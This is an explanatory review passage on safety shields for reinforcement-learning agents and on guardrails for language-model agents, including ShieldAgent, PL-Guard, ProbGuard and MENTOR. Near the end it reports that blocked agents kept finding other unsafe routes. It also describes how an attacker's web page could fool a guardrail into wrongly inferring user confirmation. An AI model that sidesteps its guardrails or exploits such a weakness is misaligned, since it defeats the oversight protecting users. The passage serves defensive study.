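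Their guarantee applies the single-agent result to each agent separately. In every state, each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as its base policy, according to that agent's own shield. As with a single agent, this doesn't guarantee that each step is safe, and it doesn't rule out dangerous combinations of actions. Suppose each drone enters the gap with probability 0.5, and each shield uses that figure as the chance of meeting the other drone. Entering then has a safety of 0.5 and waiting a safety of 1, so reweighting lowers each drone's probability of entering to one third. The probability that both enter and crash falls from 1/4 to 1/9.

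Separate blocking shields can prevent the crash, but if each must allow for anything the other drone might do, both have to forbid entering, and neither drone ever gets through. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem with *contracts*, which consist of one promise per agent. If the second drone promises to wait and its shield enforces that promise, the first drone's shield can let the first drone enter.

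Before training, a program checks that the promises together imply the safety rule and that the agents can keep them. It uses a fixed-point computation like the one for a single blocking shield. During training, the agents switch between approved contracts from one episode to the next, and a selection algorithm favours those that earn the most reward.

In one test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The contract requires the first two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal. In this environment and two of the other five, separate shields without a contract could not satisfy the safety rule. The contracts guarantee safety at every step for all the agents together, but they require a model of the possible transitions, which a probabilistic logic shield does not.

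### Norms in games

Chatterji and Acar tested their shields in several games, with five random seeds each. In *Stag-Hunt*, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag requires both players and gives the highest reward, but a player who tries it alone receives a penalty. Without shields, PPO agents learned to hunt hares and earned a mean reward of 1.99. With a shield that classified hunting hares as unsafe, they earned a mean reward of 5.00.

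The game has only two actions, so this shield leaves the agents no choice, and they would earn 5.00 even with untrained networks. The same is true in *Centipede*, where two players can stop at any time to take the larger share of a growing pot. Unshielded PPO agents averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 37. Agents whose shields forbade stopping earned 100.5 in every run.

Another, less strict shield for Stag-Hunt had a target of 60 percent stags and 40 percent hares, a mix from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Each action's risk is the absolute difference between its target share and its share of the agent's last 50 choices. With this shield, the agents hunted stags 58 percent of the time.

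The published formulas cannot explain this result. An agent that has hunted stags 10 percentage points too often has hunted hares 10 points too rarely. Both differences are 0.1, so both actions have a safety of 0.9 and reweighting them leaves the policy unchanged. The safety loss has no effect either, because no change in the policy would make it safer. The software presumably uses a different formula.

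Agents have more to learn in a grid version of Stag-Hunt, where two of them move around a 5 by 5 grid for 200 steps. An agent earns 2 for harvesting a plant and loses 2 for trying to catch a stag alone. If the agents catch a stag together, each earns 10. The weak shield only requires them to move in on the stag when both are next to it. The strong shield also makes each agent walk to the stag and wait there for the other.

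| Shield | Plants | Stags | Failed solo hunts | Episode reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

The strong shield produced by far the highest reward, but it allows an agent at most two of its five moves, and following those moves leads to the stag, so most of its success comes from the rules. The weak shield is better evidence of learning, because the agents still had to discover that going near the stag was worthwhile. Their rewards varied widely, with a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 35.

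The agents with the strong shield may also have learned to follow most of the rules themselves. Chatterji and Acar report a mean safety of 0.95 for these agents. The shielded policy should have a safety of exactly 1, because the sensors were exact and the rules contained no probabilities, so the reported value probably describes the base policy. Removing the shields after training would test this.

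### Shielding only some of the agents

Chatterji and Acar also put five agents in the grid and gave the strong shield to only some of them. The group caught more stags when more of its agents had shields. The effect was strongest when all five agents used the same neural networks. In that case, two shielded agents were enough to make a clear difference.

This may be because a shielded agent waits beside the stag, which makes hunting profitable for an unshielded agent that happens to come by. The shielded agents' experience may also change the shared network that controls the others.

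A second game, the *public goods game*, helps to separate the two. Each of five players can keep some money or put it in a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor and divided equally. If the factor is 3, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.6 coins to that player, whatever the others do, although the group as a whole gains. One player's cooperation therefore doesn't make it more profitable for another to cooperate.

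The shielded agents in this game had to contribute every time, so average cooperation was bound to rise with their number. But for a given number of shielded agents, groups that shared all their networks cooperated at least as much as the other groups, and often more, which suggests that the shields also had an effect through the shared networks. When the average factor was only 0.5, contributing destroyed half the money, and the shields lowered the group's reward because a shield enforces its norm even when the norm is a bad one.

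Chatterji and Acar attribute the effect to the learning signals that shielded agents still receive. But under the PLPG formula, an agent with only one permitted action should receive no signal, because its shielded policy is the same whatever the network outputs, so both gradients in the formula are zero. The software may compute part of the update from the base policy, which would also explain the puzzling result in Car Racing.

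### Learning values instead of policies

*Q-learning* is an alternative to policy gradients. The agent learns a number Q(s, a) for each action, here an estimate of the return that follows it rather than of its risk, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Chatterji and Acar add a safety penalty to the usual error that Q-learning minimises:

(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))² − α · ln P_π⁺(safe|s).

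The first part compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward r just received and the discounted value of the best next action. The second part is PLPG's safety loss.

They prove that this method finds the best safe policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table, keeps trying every safe action and has perfect safety information. Under these conditions every action's safety is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and the method reduces to Q-learning over the safe actions. The proof therefore doesn't cover the penalty's effect when sensors are uncertain. The proof also takes the maximum over safe actions only, whereas the formula includes blocked actions, which the agent never tries. If a blocked action starts with too high an estimate, nothing corrects it, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

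The penalty's effect also depends on how the agent explores. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. A small change in the estimates usually doesn't change this policy, so the penalty has no gradient. The penalty can influence learning if the agent chooses actions by softmax instead.

Shields made little difference to the safety of Q-learning in a test where a single agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the middle half of the track. Safety was mostly above 0.9 even without a shield, and the shield reacted only after the cart had left the permitted area.

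### From written policies to weighted rules

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to click on a web page, book a flight or delete a file. The rules it should follow are usually in documents written for people. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn these documents into logical rules. The model splits vague rules into ones that software can check and merges duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. The system then groups the rules by the action they concern.

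When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules. It then marks each attribute in those rules as true or false, using language models, content filters and searches of the agent's history. It bases its decision on a *Markov logic network*, which gives every rule a weight. The greater the total weight of the rules a situation satisfies, the more probable that situation is.

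Suppose an agent wants to delete a file. One rule, with weight 2, allows this only if the user has confirmed it. Another, with weight 1, allows it only if the file belongs to the user. The file does belong to the user, who has not confirmed. Deleting it satisfies only the second rule, while not deleting it satisfies both, so

P(delete) = e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.12.

The probability of not deleting is 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action if the probability of taking it minus the probability of not taking it is at least a threshold ε. Here the difference is −0.76. If the user had confirmed, both options would satisfy both rules and the difference would be 0. Rules that only forbid actions can never make the difference positive, so ε has to be zero or negative for the agent to do anything. With ε = −0.5, ShieldAgent would block the unconfirmed deletion. But it would allow the deletion of someone else's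 file if the user had confirmed it, because breaking only the rule with weight 1 gives a difference of −0.46.

Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some are inaccurate or unimportant, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause too many false alarms. The system learns the weights from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Each weight measures how much its rule matters to the decision, unlike the 0.9 in the car's crash rule, which is the probability of a crash.

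ShieldAgent also differs from a probabilistic logic shield in having to record each attribute as true or false. If a model is 60 percent sure that the user has confirmed a file deletion, and ShieldAgent records the confirmation as true, the rule no longer counts against the deletion. A probabilistic logic shield with the same rule would give the deletion a safety of 0.6.

### How well ShieldAgent works

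Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,110 recorded runs by web agents in six environments, such as a shop and a code repository. They produced the unsafe runs by attacking an agent through its memory or through the pages it visited. ShieldAgent classified 90.4 percent of runs correctly for memory attacks and 91.7 percent for page attacks. It wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of safe runs on average and found 90.1 percent of the broken rules.

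ShieldAgent's reported lead of 11.3 percent over the best earlier method is a relative difference, measured against a method that asks GPT-4o about each rule in turn. GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail that also uses a language model, had a higher average accuracy than that method, 83.1 compared with 81.8 percent. ShieldAgent's lead over GuardAgent is about 8 percentage points. ShieldAgent was also faster, at 31 to 34 seconds per run compared with 59 to 62.

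Results were weaker when ShieldAgent supervised a working agent and gave it feedback. Among the tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with the policies rose from 23 to 51 percent in the code repository and from 68 to 81 percent on a map site, the highest rate in any environment.

These figures come from ShieldAgent's developers. Two later papers, *AgentAuditor* (2025) and *ToolSafe* (2026), test an unrelated judge model that is also called "ShieldAgent".

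### Keeping the probabilities

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the method most similar to the probabilistic logic shield, checks chatbot answers rather than actions. It prompts a language model with a true-or-false question about each attribute, for example "the request is harmful". It takes the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1. A ProbLog program then computes the probability of each kind of violation. If any of these exceeds 0.5, the model writes a new answer.

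In one test, the chatbot initially refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model gave a probability of 0.867 that the answer was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The program multiplied these to get a 0.539 probability that the refusal was unnecessary, so the chatbot then answered the question.

This multiplication treats the two attributes as independent, which can underestimate the risk. If a request and its answer are each harmful with probability 0.7, the product is 0.49, and PL-Guard keeps the answer. But if both judgements depend on the same uncertainty, such as the meaning of one word, the probability that both are harmful is 0.7.

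The table shows results on 450 test questions, as judged by a different language model:

| Method | Harmful help with unsafe requests | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard prevented more harmful answers than the judge but refused almost three times as many safe requests. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that PL-Guard's probabilities are not calibrated, but a person can trace its mistakes to their source. In one case, the program's output was correct given its inputs, but the model had assigned a probability of only 0.06 that a request for someone else's official record was harmful.

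### Looking ahead and offering alternatives

A guardrail that checks one action at a time can intervene too late. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Their system represents each situation by true-or-false attributes and learns from past runs how often one situation leads to another. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and kept task completion at 80 percent of its original level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but lowered task completion further. The learned frequencies are specific to one agent, so a new agent requires new data.

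Blocking unsafe actions is often not enough to get a task done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one in which 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore built a shield that also suggests what to do next. A language model translates a company manual into temporal logic, and a program solves a game between the agent and its environment, as it would for a blocking shield. If the manual requires checking the distance before booking a trip and the agent tries to book first, the shield blocks the booking and suggests checking the distance. It also tracks unfulfilled duties and prevents the agent from finishing while any remain, up to a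 limit on the number of calls.

The shield can return its decision as text or change the model's output probabilities directly. Like an action mask, the direct method gives zero probability to words that could only begin a forbidden call, but it also raises the probability of words that begin a useful one. It suits weak models that don't respond to written feedback, but it needs access to the model's word probabilities.

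Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. Llama 3.1, a small model, succeeded on none of the banking tasks without a shield, on 76 percent with written feedback and on 43 percent with changed word probabilities. On retail tasks, written feedback raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 21 to 40 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 23 to 26 percent.

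### What a language model's judgement does to the guarantee

| | Source of the attributes | Numbers in the rules | Effect on a risky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic shield | Sensor networks, as probabilities | Probabilities of harm | Less likely |
| ShieldAgent | Models and tools, as true or false | Learned weights | Blocked, with an explanation |
| PL-Guard | Language model, as probabilities | None | Rewritten above a threshold |
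| MENTOR | Tool data and a language model's labels | None | Blocked, with an alternative |

Only the first of these systems trains the agent through the shield. The others supervise a model that is already trained, so they do not train it to propose safer actions without a shield.

MENTOR has the strongest guarantee of the three guardrails for language models. Its final check always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. In the same experiments, a language model used as a judge blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 12 runs and allowed it in 2. If the labels are right and the formal rules match the manual, MENTOR never lets a forbidden call through. But both conditions depend on language models. Anand and colleagues test the translated rules on examples that a language model also wrote, and they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the rules correct. On one benchmark that Dantas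 and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34 percent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Errors in labels add up over a task. If each of 20 judgements is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all 20 are right in only 67 percent of tasks. Dantas and colleagues found no system with a formal guarantee for whole tasks, and they rate most of the evidence in this field as very uncertain.

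A camera's mistakes are mostly accidental, but an attacker may deliberately cause a language model's errors by writing the text from which it infers attributes. The attacks in ShieldAgent's benchmark targeted the agent, but an attacker who knew about the guardrail could also write a web page that makes it wrongly infer that the user has already confirmed.
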